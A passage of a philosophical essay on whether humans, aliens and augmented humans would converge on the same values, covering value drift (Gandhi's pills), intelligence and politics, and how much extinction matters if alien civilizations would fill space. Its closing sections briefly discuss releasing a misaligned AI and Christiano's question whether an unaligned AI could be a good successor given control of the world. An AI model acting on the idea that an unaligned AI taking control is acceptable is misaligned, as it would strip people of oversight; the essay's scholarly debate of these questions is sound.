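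People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their values may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who leave the same place in different directions are still close after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. And people often agree because they are under pressure to conform. After years of pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation in 1890 that ended the church's support for polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

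Moorhouse and MacAskill are equally cautious about moral progress. Modern values shaped us, so we naturally prefer them to older ones. Much of the progress also came from people who campaigned for themselves, as enslaved people and women did. Chickens cannot do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day.

The Forethought essay argues that different people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if moral realism is true than if anti-realism is, but that the correct view would probably seem strange and even alien to most of them. Some philosophers hold that moral beliefs always motivate the people who have them. In that case, people might avoid learning a truth that would make them give up what they love. If moral beliefs don't always motivate, people might learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

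If anti-realism is true, people may find it easier to act on their considered values, but have less reason to reach the same ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that ethics has many "free parameters", choices that a general theory leaves open. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which physical structures produce the most pleasure for a given amount of energy. Their methods of reflection would have free parameters too, such as how much weight to give simple theories when they conflict with strong intuitions.

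Advice from a superintelligence might correct people's errors of fact and reasoning, but they could choose different advisers or ignore the advice. Wealth might not make people aim at the good either. Billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give about $50 billion a year to charity, or about 6 per cent of those earnings.

This analysis makes a persuasive case against expecting perfect or nearly perfect agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill need such close agreement because they are asking whether the future will be nearly as good as possible, and they think small moral differences could waste most of its value. A common goal system for different species could require less agreement. Humans and aliens who disagreed about the best possible experience might still conclude, after reflection, that nobody should torture children. The argument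 about free parameters gives little reason to doubt that kind of agreement.

### Evidence from evolution

Evolution sometimes produces the same solution more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, and bats and dolphins separately evolved echolocation to find prey. The philosopher Russell Powell argues in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) that minds also evolved more than once, with complex brains and rich perception arising separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in cephalopods such as octopuses. He thinks we might therefore expect minds wherever complex animals evolve, but he is much less confident that evolution elsewhere would produce a species with technology and culture like ours.

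Different lineages evolved similar eyes because light behaves the same way everywhere. Some rules of social life may be equally general. If two animals meet repeatedly and can remember each other, both can gain by returning favours and refusing to help cheats. An extraterrestrial species that lives in groups would be in the same position, so it might well evolve gratitude and resentment, or something that works like them.

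But evolution can converge on more than one way of life. Ants, termites and naked mole-rats independently evolved colonies in which most members help a few others to breed. A species with the hive morality of Darwin's bees could therefore be as typical a result of evolution as a species like ours. Octopuses have eyes that resemble ours, but most of them live alone, so a clever animal may not need much social life.

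A more ambitious argument, published in 2025, concentrates on the aliens that matter most for the future of space. A civilization able to cross space has to win a series of contests that eliminate most competitors:

1. Some kinds of chemistry produce complex life sooner than others. Carbon and water are the likely winners.
2. Only planets that stay habitable for billions of years have time to produce intelligence.
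3. One species comes to dominate its planet, probably a social species that lives on land and learns well from others.
4. Within that species, regions with good farmland, energy and trade routes grow powerful first.
5. Societies that encourage science and trade overtake the rest.
6. Companies with the most skill, capital and computing power build advanced artificial intelligence.
7. A few people in or near those companies have the most influence over what it does.

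Other filters remove civilizations that destroy themselves by war or by damaging their climate. The survivors would have had to deal with cheats and with agents who do not do what they were hired to do, so they would probably have norms of fairness and accountability. On this argument, their values might still differ from ours but would vary less than people often assume, and we know too little about how a civilization's character affects its future to say that ours would do better.

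The argument reasonably separates the minds that spread from all the minds that could exist. But the last four contests rely heavily on Earth's history, and we cannot tell from one planet whether trade and private companies are typical of species that reach the stars or just one way to get there. A hive species might coordinate a space programme without either. Throgs could also get through most of the contests, since these favour power and order at home rather than kindness to outsiders.

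### Evidence from human beings

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested whether cooperation has the same moral value across human societies in "Is It Good to Cooperate?" (2019). They searched more than 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping one's family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

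They found 962 cases in which a source showed whether people approved of one of these behaviours, and people approved in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed he was not afraid of others. This looks like a conflict between two of the seven values, in which courage counted for more than property. The researchers found most of the seven values in most societies, but not all seven in every society.

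This is good evidence that human societies have a common stock of moral values. It is weaker evidence that they would agree after reflecting and learning more, because the study recorded only what people already approved of. It also did not measure how people rank these values when they conflict. A society could praise all seven behaviours and still attack its neighbours, since bravery and loyalty help in a raid. Darwin's bees might praise helping the group more than any human society does.

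Professional philosophers have reflected more than most people, and they still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected answers from 1,785 philosophers. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Respondents could choose more than one of the main theories of right and wrong. About 32 per cent favoured deontology, which gives a central place to duties, 31 per cent consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37 per cent virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

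They also disagreed about eating meat. About 48 per cent accepted or leaned towards eating it, 27 per cent towards vegetarianism and 18 per cent towards veganism. These philosophers belong to one species and have read many of the same books, so their disagreement is some evidence that reflection does not easily lead different minds to the same values. But a career in philosophy is very short compared with the reflection envisaged in extrapolated volition, and philosophers have an incentive to disagree because it earns them more attention than agreeing does.

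Human agreement, even across 60 societies, tells us little about extraterrestrials because the societies are not independent. Their members inherited the same emotions from the same ancestors, and many of the societies had traded, fought or exchanged ideas.

The convergent morality thesis covers three possible outcomes of full reflection: each human ends up with different values, humans converge only with each other, or convergence is universal. Learning that nearly all humans would agree after full reflection would rule out the first. The probabilities of the other two, initially 15 and 45 per cent, would rise to 25 and 75 per cent. Universal convergence would still be three times as likely as convergence among humans only, because humans agree in both cases. Someone who had started with 30 per cent for each would now have 50 per cent for each. Even perfect human agreement would therefore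 not narrow the disagreement about the relative likelihood of these two outcomes.

If people could not agree on values even after all the reflection they wanted, it would be surprising if humans and aliens did, since they have much less in common. Human disagreement could therefore be stronger evidence against universal convergence than human agreement would be for it.

### What discovering other life could show

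The philosopher Mulgan, in *The ethics of ET*, argues that even a discovery of simple extraterrestrial life could bear on the question. His conclusion concerns *non-naturalism*, a strong form of moral realism on which moral facts are not reducible to anything science studies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans have explored only a tiny part of the galaxy. If we found that life had arisen there twice, independently, we could infer that it is very common.
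2. We see no sign of any lasting alien civilization, and we could no longer explain this by the rarity of life.
3. One explanation is that every species able to spread through the galaxy chooses not to. The choice must be universal, because a single exception could remain visible for a very long time.
4. Species with different biologies would be unlikely to make the same choice unless they had discovered values that motivate any sufficiently rational being.
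5. Finding independent life would therefore make it more probable that such values exist.

Mulgan calls this explanation "Kantian Wontianism", because the aliens *won't* expand and because Kant thought reason could motivate by itself. He admits that the idea is speculative and that the support for it is not decisive. One objection is that humans have developed radio and nuclear weapons without converging on the same values. Mulgan could reply that only a civilization with a much deeper understanding of the universe could last long enough for us to see it.

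However, finding only microbes would also make other explanations of the silence more probable. Life could be common but intelligence very rare, or interstellar travel could be too difficult for anyone. Aliens might also hide because they fear a hostile civilization, in which case they would need to share a desire to survive but would not need to share moral values. Each of these explanations seems at least as likely as universal moral agreement, so the discovery should probably raise our confidence in non-naturalism only slightly.

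The silence is better evidence against particular kinds of convergence. Mulgan points out that aliens who wanted to maximize total welfare would fill the galaxy with happy beings, and we would notice. If advanced civilizations are common and old, they probably have not all become total utilitarians. A utilitarian who expects all advanced minds to agree with her therefore has reason to hope that they are rare, or that something physically prevents them from spreading.

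Records from several civilizations would be much better evidence than silence. They would have to date from before the civilizations made contact, since the Mormon case shows how outside pressure can change what people believe. Agreement about theft or promises would be weak evidence, because any society might find rules about these useful. It would be stronger evidence if unrelated species had all come to protect creatures that could never help or threaten them.

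We would learn most from a species that began with values very unlike ours and changed them because of argument, even though the change brought it no advantage. For example, records from a hive world might show that workers had killed their brothers for a million years, could easily have continued, and stopped because a philosopher persuaded them that the brothers' lives mattered. One such case would support Sidgwick's guess about the superior bee, and several from unrelated worlds would be strong evidence for convergence.

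## Whether augmented humans would keep human values

A hive species would have to reason its way out of instincts that no human has, but an augmented human would start with human values. If her abilities grew gradually, she could also judge each change before she made it, and stop if she disliked the results. Human values therefore seem more likely to survive augmentation than to arise independently on another planet. But each change may alter the standards she uses to judge the next.

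### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that radical augmentation could be good for most people. He calls a being *posthuman* if its capacity for health, thinking or emotion far exceeds anything a present human could reach without new technology. He assumes posthumans would have the same moral status as humans, so they need not be post-persons.

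Bostrom asks readers to imagine their 170th birthday. They have invented new forms of art, they sympathise with people who suffer misfortunes, and they belong to an organisation that reduces the suffering of wild animals. This life is attractive partly because Bostrom has filled it with things people already value. He still has to explain why someone whose mind had changed so much would care about those things.

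In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) draws partly on a theory by the philosopher David Lewis to connect posthuman values with ours. Under this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. "Wanting to want" excludes cravings that people would rather not have, such as a smoker's.

The theory allows for values that people do not yet recognise. Young children cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, but many of them would want to want it if they understood it. Posthumans might likewise enjoy something that we cannot imagine but that is already a value for us. We could then pursue it without giving up our present values.

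Bostrom thinks people's behaviour shows that they would welcome greater abilities. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with less talent, and most healthy 90-year-olds want to live another year. He also warns against relying on what people say they want. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent later said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without alcohol, tobacco or stress.

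Bostrom admits that none of these people meets Lewis's standard of perfect knowledge and clear thinking. He also notes that some musicians may have become good because they loved music more than most people to begin with. A violinist with thirty years' practice still has a human brain, so her wish to play better is weak evidence of what she would want with a different one.

Lewis's theory is hard to apply here because the process that acquaints someone with a new good might also create her liking for it. Suppose an implant lets a woman sense magnetic fields and also makes them all feel wonderful. She reports that she has discovered a great good that the rest of us are missing. She may be right, but she would say the same if the implant had only given her a new craving and made her approve of it. To use the theory, we would need to know what she would want if she could sense the fields but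 the implant had not altered her preferences.

Values might also survive in name only. Rubin (2009) worries that familiar aims would change their meaning in ways we cannot now understand. For example, two augmented people who shared all their memories might still call themselves friends, though neither could ever tell the other anything new. The philosopher Allen Porter points out that Bostrom traces transhumanism to humanist values such as tolerance, democracy and concern for others, and that such claims of continuity can reassure people who fear a radical break.

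### Agar on what we would lose

Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) opposes radical augmentation. He argues that what is worth valuing depends partly on what kind of being you are, so experiences that are precious to humans may be worth little to posthumans. A radically augmented woman could therefore lose what made her life good, even if her new life was excellent by posthuman standards. This objection does not depend on post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons.

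In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar accepts moderate improvements. He distinguishes the results of an activity from the goods people find in doing it. A runner wants to finish a marathon quickly, but she also values the training, the tiredness and the company of others who find it hard. Slightly stronger legs would give her a better time without changing the rest. If she could run the distance in four minutes, she would get a far better result but lose most of her reasons for running.

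Bostrom replies that people who learn to enjoy difficult music can still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans who found old challenges too easy could take on harder ones. The first reply suggests that some human pleasures would survive. The second is weaker, because it offers a replacement for what the runner loved. She might well enjoy the replacement, but Agar argues that she has reason to care about what she has now.

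How much this matters depends on the kind of desire she would lose. Bostrom points out that people need sleep only while they have bodies that get tired, so needing it now is no reason to refuse a body that doesn't. A father's desire for his daughter to do well is different. He has it even when he isn't thinking about her, and he would be appalled by a drug that ended both his concern and his distress at losing it. Bostrom accepts that commitments like this can give a person reason to refuse augmentation, but he thinks most of them could survive it. He also thinks a father with better abilities could look after his daughter better, but that is true only if the father still wants to.

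Bostrom lists conditions under which someone would most clearly remain the same person:

1. The changes add or improve abilities without removing any.
2. They happen gradually.
3. The person chooses each step freely and competently.
4. She can still use her old abilities from time to time.
5. She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires.
6. She keeps many of her relationships.
7. The changes fit her own story of her life.

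He adds that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. If people normally became posthuman at some age, he argues, we would pity anyone who failed to.

This last argument proves too little. If people normally lost all sympathy for others at forty, those over forty might well pity anyone who kept it. The comparison with childhood also overlooks that parents have already grown up. They know roughly what their children will become, and approve of it by standards that have little to do with the child's present wishes. Nobody has undergone the change that Bostrom recommends. *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (Vaccari 2019) also rejects the claim that posthumanity would benefit us.

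### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and choosing the one they prefer. Some experiences teach us things we can learn only by having them, such as how an unfamiliar fruit tastes. Some also change what we care about most, as having a child often does. When an experience does both, we cannot know beforehand how good it will be for us, and we will judge it afterward by different preferences.

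One of her examples is a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say they love their new lives and would never go back. Their reports are poor evidence, because becoming a vampire may have made them like being vampires. Radical augmentation would raise the same difficulty. If every augmented human were delighted with the change, an unaugmented person could not tell whether their lives had improved or they had become easier to please.

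Paul suggests that we can still choose rationally by asking whether we want to discover what the new life would be like and who we would become. That curiosity is a reasonable basis for choosing parenthood or a new sense, but not for choosing a change that would endanger other people, such as turning from a pacifist into a murderer.

The pacifist can also reject that change without knowing how it would feel, because he knows that people would die. Paul's argument therefore applies best to what augmentation would be like for the person herself. People can often judge in advance whether they would still keep promises or care for strangers, if someone can predict how the change will affect their conduct.

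Given our ignorance, Bostrom proposes that we explore gradually and learn from one another's experience. Small steps would make each change easier to predict, but a series of them could still leave a person with values she would not have agreed to at the start.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he does not want people to die and knows the pill would make him kill them.

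Gandhi is then again offered a million dollars, this time to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He can repeat the deal as often as he likes.

Suppose that Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to five percentage points less reluctant to use violence than he is at that moment. The original Gandhi would stop after five pills, because he trusts himself to remain a pacifist at 95 per cent of his original reluctance but not below that. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 per cent and minds violence slightly less, so he would be comfortable taking it.

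| Pills taken | Reluctance left | Money received | Lowest level he now accepts | Would the original Gandhi agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | 95% | Yes |
| 5 | 95% | $5 million | 90% | Yes, but no further |
| 50 | 50% | $50 million | 45% | No |
| 95 | 5% | $95 million | 0% | No |
| 100 | 0% | $100 million | 0% | No |

After a hundred pills Gandhi is killing people in the streets of Delhi, though none of his choices seemed wrong to him at the time. He compared each step with the person he had just become, rather than with the person he was at the start, as the original Gandhi would have done.

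Gandhi's changes also meet several of Bostrom's conditions. They are gradual, he chooses each one freely, and he can keep his memories and most of his abilities. If he tells himself that he is raising money for charity, the changes may fit the story of his life for a long time. Bostrom offers his conditions as a test of whether someone remains the same person, and the example shows that someone can pass much of this test and still lose the value he cared about most.

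Refusing even the first pill would be safe, but Gandhi would give up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly affects his behaviour. Alexander suggests that he commit himself in advance, for example by giving the things he treasures most to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. Alexander calls a limit like this a "Schelling fence", after points that are arbitrary in themselves but become important because people treat them as dividing lines.

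The friend must also refuse to renegotiate. At 95 per cent, Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90 per cent, and he may sincerely promise to stop there. The penalty must also still matter to him after the pills have changed him. If they made him indifferent to his possessions, the threat of losing them would no longer stop him.

Someone who planned to augment herself could write down what she would never agree to become, and let unaugmented friends decide whether each new step crossed the line. They would compare her with her original description rather than with last year's version of her. This would be harder to enforce than Gandhi's limit of five pills, because as she became cleverer, she would get better at finding gaps in the rules and persuading her friends to change them.

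A commitment to limit changes to one's values can also protect bad values. A slave owner in 1800 might take pills that each make him 1 per cent less comfortable with slavery. If he commits to stopping after five, he keeps his slaves. His commitment works the same way as Gandhi's, but most people now would want him to break it.

### Whether intelligence changes people's values

The pills act on Gandhi's values directly. Augmentation might raise only intelligence, and researchers have some evidence about how intelligence relates to people's attitudes.

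*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), by Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale, studied a representative sample of 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, who took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about their social attitudes at 30. Those who scored higher as children were more likely to oppose racism, support working women, hold socially liberal views and trust the democratic system. Deary and colleagues call the association strong. Educational qualifications explained part of it, but the social class of people's jobs explained none. The pattern was very similar in men and women.

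This design cannot rule out that clever children tended to grow up in liberal homes. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) addressed this by comparing siblings in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*. They studied more than 300 American families with biological or adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered political questions at about 32. Edwards and colleagues combined measures of authoritarianism, equality, social liberalism and economic policy into one scale, on which higher scores meant more left-wing views.

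They also used *polygenic scores*, which estimate a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Children inherit variants from each parent at random, so researchers who take the parents' scores into account can treat inheritance somewhat like a randomised experiment. The table gives the estimated change on the political scale, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of IQ (about 15 points).

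| Comparison | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Siblings | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Siblings, allowing for education and income | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Genetic estimate, allowing for parents' scores | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Genetic estimate, also allowing for education and income | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The sibling estimate means that 15 extra IQ points would move someone from the middle of the political scale to about the 60th percentile, a noticeable shift that would still leave many intelligent people conservative. The genetic estimates are less reliable. Edwards and colleagues calculated that their method had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 once they allowed for parents' scores, and they think their significant genetic results are probably too large. Neither the sibling nor the genetic estimate remained statistically significant after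 they allowed for education and income and corrected for the number of tests.

The variants might also affect politics through traits other than intelligence, such as openness to new experience. The kind of intelligence seems to matter too. According to PsyPost's *Verbal IQ predicts political participation and liberal attitudes twice as strongly*, verbal and non-verbal "performance" tests predicted general intelligence equally well, but verbal scores predicted liberal attitudes much better. An implant that improved only spatial reasoning might not change its owner's politics.

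These numbers should not be extended to radically augmented humans, because nobody in the sample had an IQ anywhere near 100 points above average. If the sibling estimate held at that level, such a person would be more left-wing than about 96 per cent of people today, but there is no evidence that the relationship continues that far. The researchers also compared people who had grown up with different abilities, rather than testing whether raising someone's intelligence changes their views.

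Political attitudes are also an imperfect measure of values. Two people who both want to help the poor may disagree about a tax because they expect it to have different effects. Greater intelligence could change someone's opinion by correcting her factual beliefs without changing her basic aims. Edwards warns, in an article carried by Nordot, that the results show what clever people choose to believe, not what is right. He adds that clever people in the past fought over questions that now seem absurd, such as how clergy should dress.

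### What advocates of augmentation fear

Some people want to raise human intelligence soon. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the race to build superintelligent machines and suggest that making some humans much smarter would be better.

One way to augment humans would be to use polygenic scores to choose or edit embryos. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, tested such scores on 10,000 white British children. The scores predicted almost nothing in infancy but accounted for 12 per cent of the differences in cognitive ability by early adulthood. Parents who used them today would therefore have only a weak guide to how clever their child would be.

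Parents who choose embryos for intelligence might also unintentionally select for other traits. If some genetic variants that raise test scores also affect personality, this selection would slightly change the personalities of the next generation. The change could be harmless or even welcome.

Embryo selection also removes one of the safeguards this case began with. An adult who takes a drug can judge the result against her earlier values, and often she can stop. A child born from a selected embryo has no earlier values, so other people must judge the step for her. Even if no one takes a pill, a family's values could drift as far as Gandhi's do if every generation approves of small changes in the next.

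Advocates of augmentation have long recognised that it could damage what people care about in other ways. Yudkowsky warned in "Growing Up Is Hard" (2009) that the parts of the brain evolved to work together, so improving one could upset the others. Bostrom lists as a risk the gradual loss of things, such as close relationships, that people value deeply but neglect while pursuing material gain. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he considers how competition might favour beings that spend no time on play, art or conversation. People might then each give up a little of what they enjoyed to keep up with rivals, even if nobody wanted the outcome.

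*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is less enthusiastic but raises a similar worry. Its author accepts mild enhancement but fears that selection would make posthumans less like humans and more like paperclip maximizers, and that some steps would be irreversible. The author values other minds to the extent that their experiences resemble human ones. A commenter objects that a species without love or humour could use the same rule to dismiss human minds. This is a good objection to treating every unfamiliar value as a loss, but the fear of competition is still just as reasonable, because beings that gave up friendship when it slowed them down would not necessarily have found anything better.

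### Telling drift from progress

Gandhi's decline is an example of *drift*, a change in values that a person would reject if she understood what had caused it and where it led. In *moral progress*, a person's values improve. A realist would say that they move closer to the truth, while an anti-realist would say that they fit better with standards the person already had. On either view, a slave owner makes moral progress if he turns against slavery because he has finally considered what it is like to be a slave.

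Suppose Ana promised her dying mother that she would never sell the family farm. She later gets an implant that greatly improves her reasoning. A year later she sells the farm, saying that promises to the dead do not bind anyone. She may have found a good argument that she could not follow before, or the implant may have weakened her love for her mother and she invented an argument to justify the sale.

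If the implant can be switched off, Ana can test whether her new view is progress or drift by going through the argument again with her old abilities and feelings. If each step still convinces her, she has probably made progress by her own standards. If she can follow every step but now sees that they don't support the conclusion, the change was probably drift. Gandhi would fail this test, because as soon as the pills wore off he would find that nothing he had learned justified the killing. Ana's opinion before or after the operation can't replace the test, since her earlier self would also have rejected good arguments she had not yet heard, and afterwards she would approve of her new view either way.

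The test is inconclusive if the argument is too difficult for Ana to follow without the implant. Critics as clever as her augmented self could look for mistakes in the argument, but they might have the same implant and the same bias.

To test whether better reasoning changes people's values, researchers could randomly assign many volunteers to treatments that improve reasoning in different ways, such as a drug, an implant or intensive training. Another group would receive a treatment that changes mood but not reasoning. If only the people with implants stopped caring about promises to the dead, the implant would be the likely cause. If everyone who reasoned better changed their mind in the same direction, and the group with altered moods did not, better reasoning would be the more likely explanation.

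Even then, the volunteers would all have started as humans, so their agreement would be weak evidence that unrelated minds would reach the same view. Researchers would also need to measure people's values before treatment, which they could not do for someone augmented as an embryo. They could compare her with unselected siblings, but they could never give her the values she would otherwise have had and ask which set she preferred.

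## How much human survival matters if other minds would fill the universe

There would be no augmented humans if humanity died out first. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that extinction would be much worse than most people think. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The second war would kill only 1 per cent more people than the first. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

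In 2022 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok combined this reasoning with Singer's principle that similar interests count equally in any species. He imagines an astronomer who studies a planet of Proxima Centauri, the star nearest the sun, and finds its night side lit up. If two neighbouring stars both have civilizations, the galaxy probably has billions of them. If humans died out, others would settle the planets they would have settled, and on Singer's principle those settlers' lives would matter as much as human lives. Most of the future value that Parfit wanted to protect would then exist anyway, so the step from peace to the first war would be the bigger one after all.

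Tabarrok thinks that discovering aliens would fill the universe if humanity died out should make people who care about the distant future more willing to take risks. Bostrom has advised them to maximize the chance of avoiding existential disaster. After such a discovery, a technology that might either destroy humanity or make it flourish would be more worth the risk. Climate change, which is unlikely to kill everyone, would become more important relative to engineered plagues.

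The argument depends on how humanity ends. A plague would leave the galaxy open to others, but a paperclip-maximizing AI would take the galaxy for itself and might destroy the aliens too. One critic replied that humans could create enormous value in our own solar system before any aliens arrived, so the second step could still be the bigger one. This is a good reply if the aliens are far away, but it is weaker if they live four light years from us.

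### How much other civilizations would take

In 2025, Riché split the replacement argument into two hypotheses. The *saturation* hypothesis is that space-faring civilizations will claim most of the resources humans could have used, whether or not humans ever leave Earth. The *similarity* hypothesis is that a human civilization would produce about as much value per unit of resources as other civilizations. If both are true, people who care about the distant future should worry less about whether humanity spreads through space and more about what it does there.

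His best guess is that other civilizations would recover about 84 per cent of our resources. This figure is not the probability that aliens exist. He started from two published models of how often civilizations arise and how fast they spread, a cautious one by Lukas Finnveden (2019) and one by Tristan Cook (2022) that he finds more plausible. Nobody knows how crowded the universe is, so he averaged over the possibilities, and the answer depends heavily on the weight each one gets.

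Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or crowded. If it is empty, humans would claim 100 galaxies that nobody else would ever use. If it is crowded, they would claim only 5, and others would take 4.5 of these if humans died out. On average, humans would claim 52.5 galaxies, and 50.25 of these would go unused if humans died out. Others would therefore take only about 4 per cent of the galaxies humans would have claimed.

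Now suppose that the crowded universe contains 100 exact copies of Earth and the empty one contains only ours. Under evidential decision theory, which Oesterheld uses to argue for cooperation with distant civilizations, we should choose as if we were choosing for every copy. The crowded universe then has 500 galaxies at stake, of which extinction would waste 50. The empty universe adds another 100, all of which extinction would waste. In total, extinction would waste 150 of the 600 galaxies, and others would recover the remaining 75 per cent.

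The published models give the same pattern:

| What we count | Recovered on Finnveden's model | Recovered on Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the effects of our own choices | At most 1% | At most 50% |
| The choices of our exact copies as well | 64% | 84% |

The 84 per cent figure comes from measuring an area on one of Cook's graphs, not from new simulations. The estimate assumes that evidential decision theory is correct, that the universe is big enough to contain exact copies of us, and that total value is what matters.

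Riché guesses that the figure might drop to about 79 per cent after accounting for stars that burn out before a later civilization reaches them. He adds that Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so a different species might evolve here and go into space in our place, which would raise the figure.

The estimate also rises with greater uncertainty about how crowded the universe is. As long as crowded universes remain possible, they contain so many more copies of us that they dominate the average. This makes the result hard to overturn by pointing out how little we know about the origin of life, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that the universe is crowded. An astrobiologist who commented on the work objected that producing a number does not necessarily make anyone more certain.

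### What extinction would cost

Let *V* be the value of what humans would do with their resources. Let *r* be the value aliens would produce from the same resources, as a proportion of what humans would produce. If humans died out, aliens would recover 84 per cent of the resources and produce 0.84*rV*. The loss is therefore

*V* − 0.84*rV* = *V*(1 − 0.84*r*)

The table gives this loss for several values of *r*. It also gives the loss if aliens recovered 64 per cent or 50 per cent of the resources.

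| Value of *r* | Loss at 84% | Loss at 64% | Loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.26*V* | 0.04*V* | 0.25*V* |
| 1 | 0.16*V* | 0.36*V* | 0.50*V* |
| 0.5 | 0.58*V* | 0.68*V* | 0.75*V* |
| 0 | *V* | *V* | *V* |
| −0.5 | 1.42*V* | 1.32*V* | 1.25*V* |

If alien civilizations are worthless, it makes no difference how many galaxies they take. If they are worse than nothing, perhaps because they are full of suffering, our extinction would lose more value than our own future held. But if aliens recover 84 per cent and *r* is above about 1.19, the formula gives a gain from our extinction.

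None of these figures includes the deaths of the people alive at the time. Those deaths would be a catastrophe whatever aliens did with the stars a billion years later, and a Kantian would deny that happy aliens could make up for them. The formula also leaves out anything humans and aliens might gain by meeting. Even 0.16*V* could be an enormous loss, since *V* may cover far more lives than have been lived so far.

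The value of *r* depends on most of the disputes about other minds. A hedonist needs to know how much aliens feel. Someone who thinks "good" refers to what human values pick out will usually choose a low figure, and someone who expects all wise species to discover the same moral truths will choose one near 1. Riché defends a figure near 1 partly by arguing that the contests a species must win to reach other stars select for similar species. His main reason is that we know too little about how a civilization's human or alien ancestry affects its distant future to predict a large difference.

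Doubt about convergence lowers *r*, however. Suppose a utilitarian thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her values are peculiar to humans, in which case alien civilizations would produce almost nothing she cares about. Otherwise they would do as well as we would. Her *r* is then 0.8 and the loss from extinction is about 0.33*V*, twice what it would be if she were certain that aliens would do as well as humans. For *r* to return to 1, she would need some reason to think that aliens might do *better* than humans by her standards. One possible reason is that humans treat many animals cruelly and another species might not.

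The formula can change which projects look best. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. One project would raise that chance to 81 per cent, and another would make the future 1 per cent better if humans survive. With no aliens, the first is worth 0.01*V* and the second 0.008*V*. If extinction would reduce the future's value by only 0.16*V*, the first is worth 0.0016*V* while the second is still worth 0.008*V*, five times as much. Preventing nuclear war would remain urgent for the sake of people alive now, but the distant future would add less to the case for it.

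One can reach a similar conclusion without considering aliens. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people can substantially influence the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. It rejects an exclusive focus on that risk, which would make sense if likely futures were sharply divided between two levels of value.

### Whether it matters that we can steer only our own future

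In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a panel discussion open to questions from anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called the similarity hypothesis implausible because people have some control over what humans do in the future but none over what aliens do.

Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns *expected* value, the average over all the ways a civilization's future might go. How much one person can change that average is a question about *marginal* value. Two civilizations may have the same expected value even if a person can influence only one of them. The participant said they had understood this, and that the human future could go in many directions, some much better than others, and they could help choose which.

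Both can be right, depending on how much difference steering makes. Suppose human and alien futures are each worth 100 on average, but people who care about the outcome can raise ours to 110. The loss from extinction would then be 110 − 84 = 26 instead of 16. Riché does not expect the difference to be that large in ordinary cases, and says that a difference below 1 per cent would hardly matter. He accepts that it could become large if we were much more certain of our influence, for example if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligent machine.

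But aliens can also work to improve their future. If some members of every civilization do this, the average alien future already includes the results. Our ability to improve our own future then makes human survival more valuable only if we would do it better than aliens, or if we judge futures by human standards. The participant's point is stronger as advice about where to spend effort, because the human future is the only one we can work to improve.

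The same participant asked what Riché thought of building a misaligned AI and releasing it, since this seemed fairly similar to letting other civilizations take over. The result would be similar for humans but could be very different for aliens, because an AI that spread through space would occupy resources they would otherwise use. If alien civilizations would be valuable, a misaligned AI that stayed on Earth would do less damage than one that left. Riché therefore suggests, as a fallback, giving early AI systems a preference against colonizing space, which their makers could remove once they were sure they could correct the systems.

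### When an unaligned machine would be a good successor

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2018 whether any unaligned AI would make a good successor. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. An unaligned AI pursues its own aims, which might still be good. He considers an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI.

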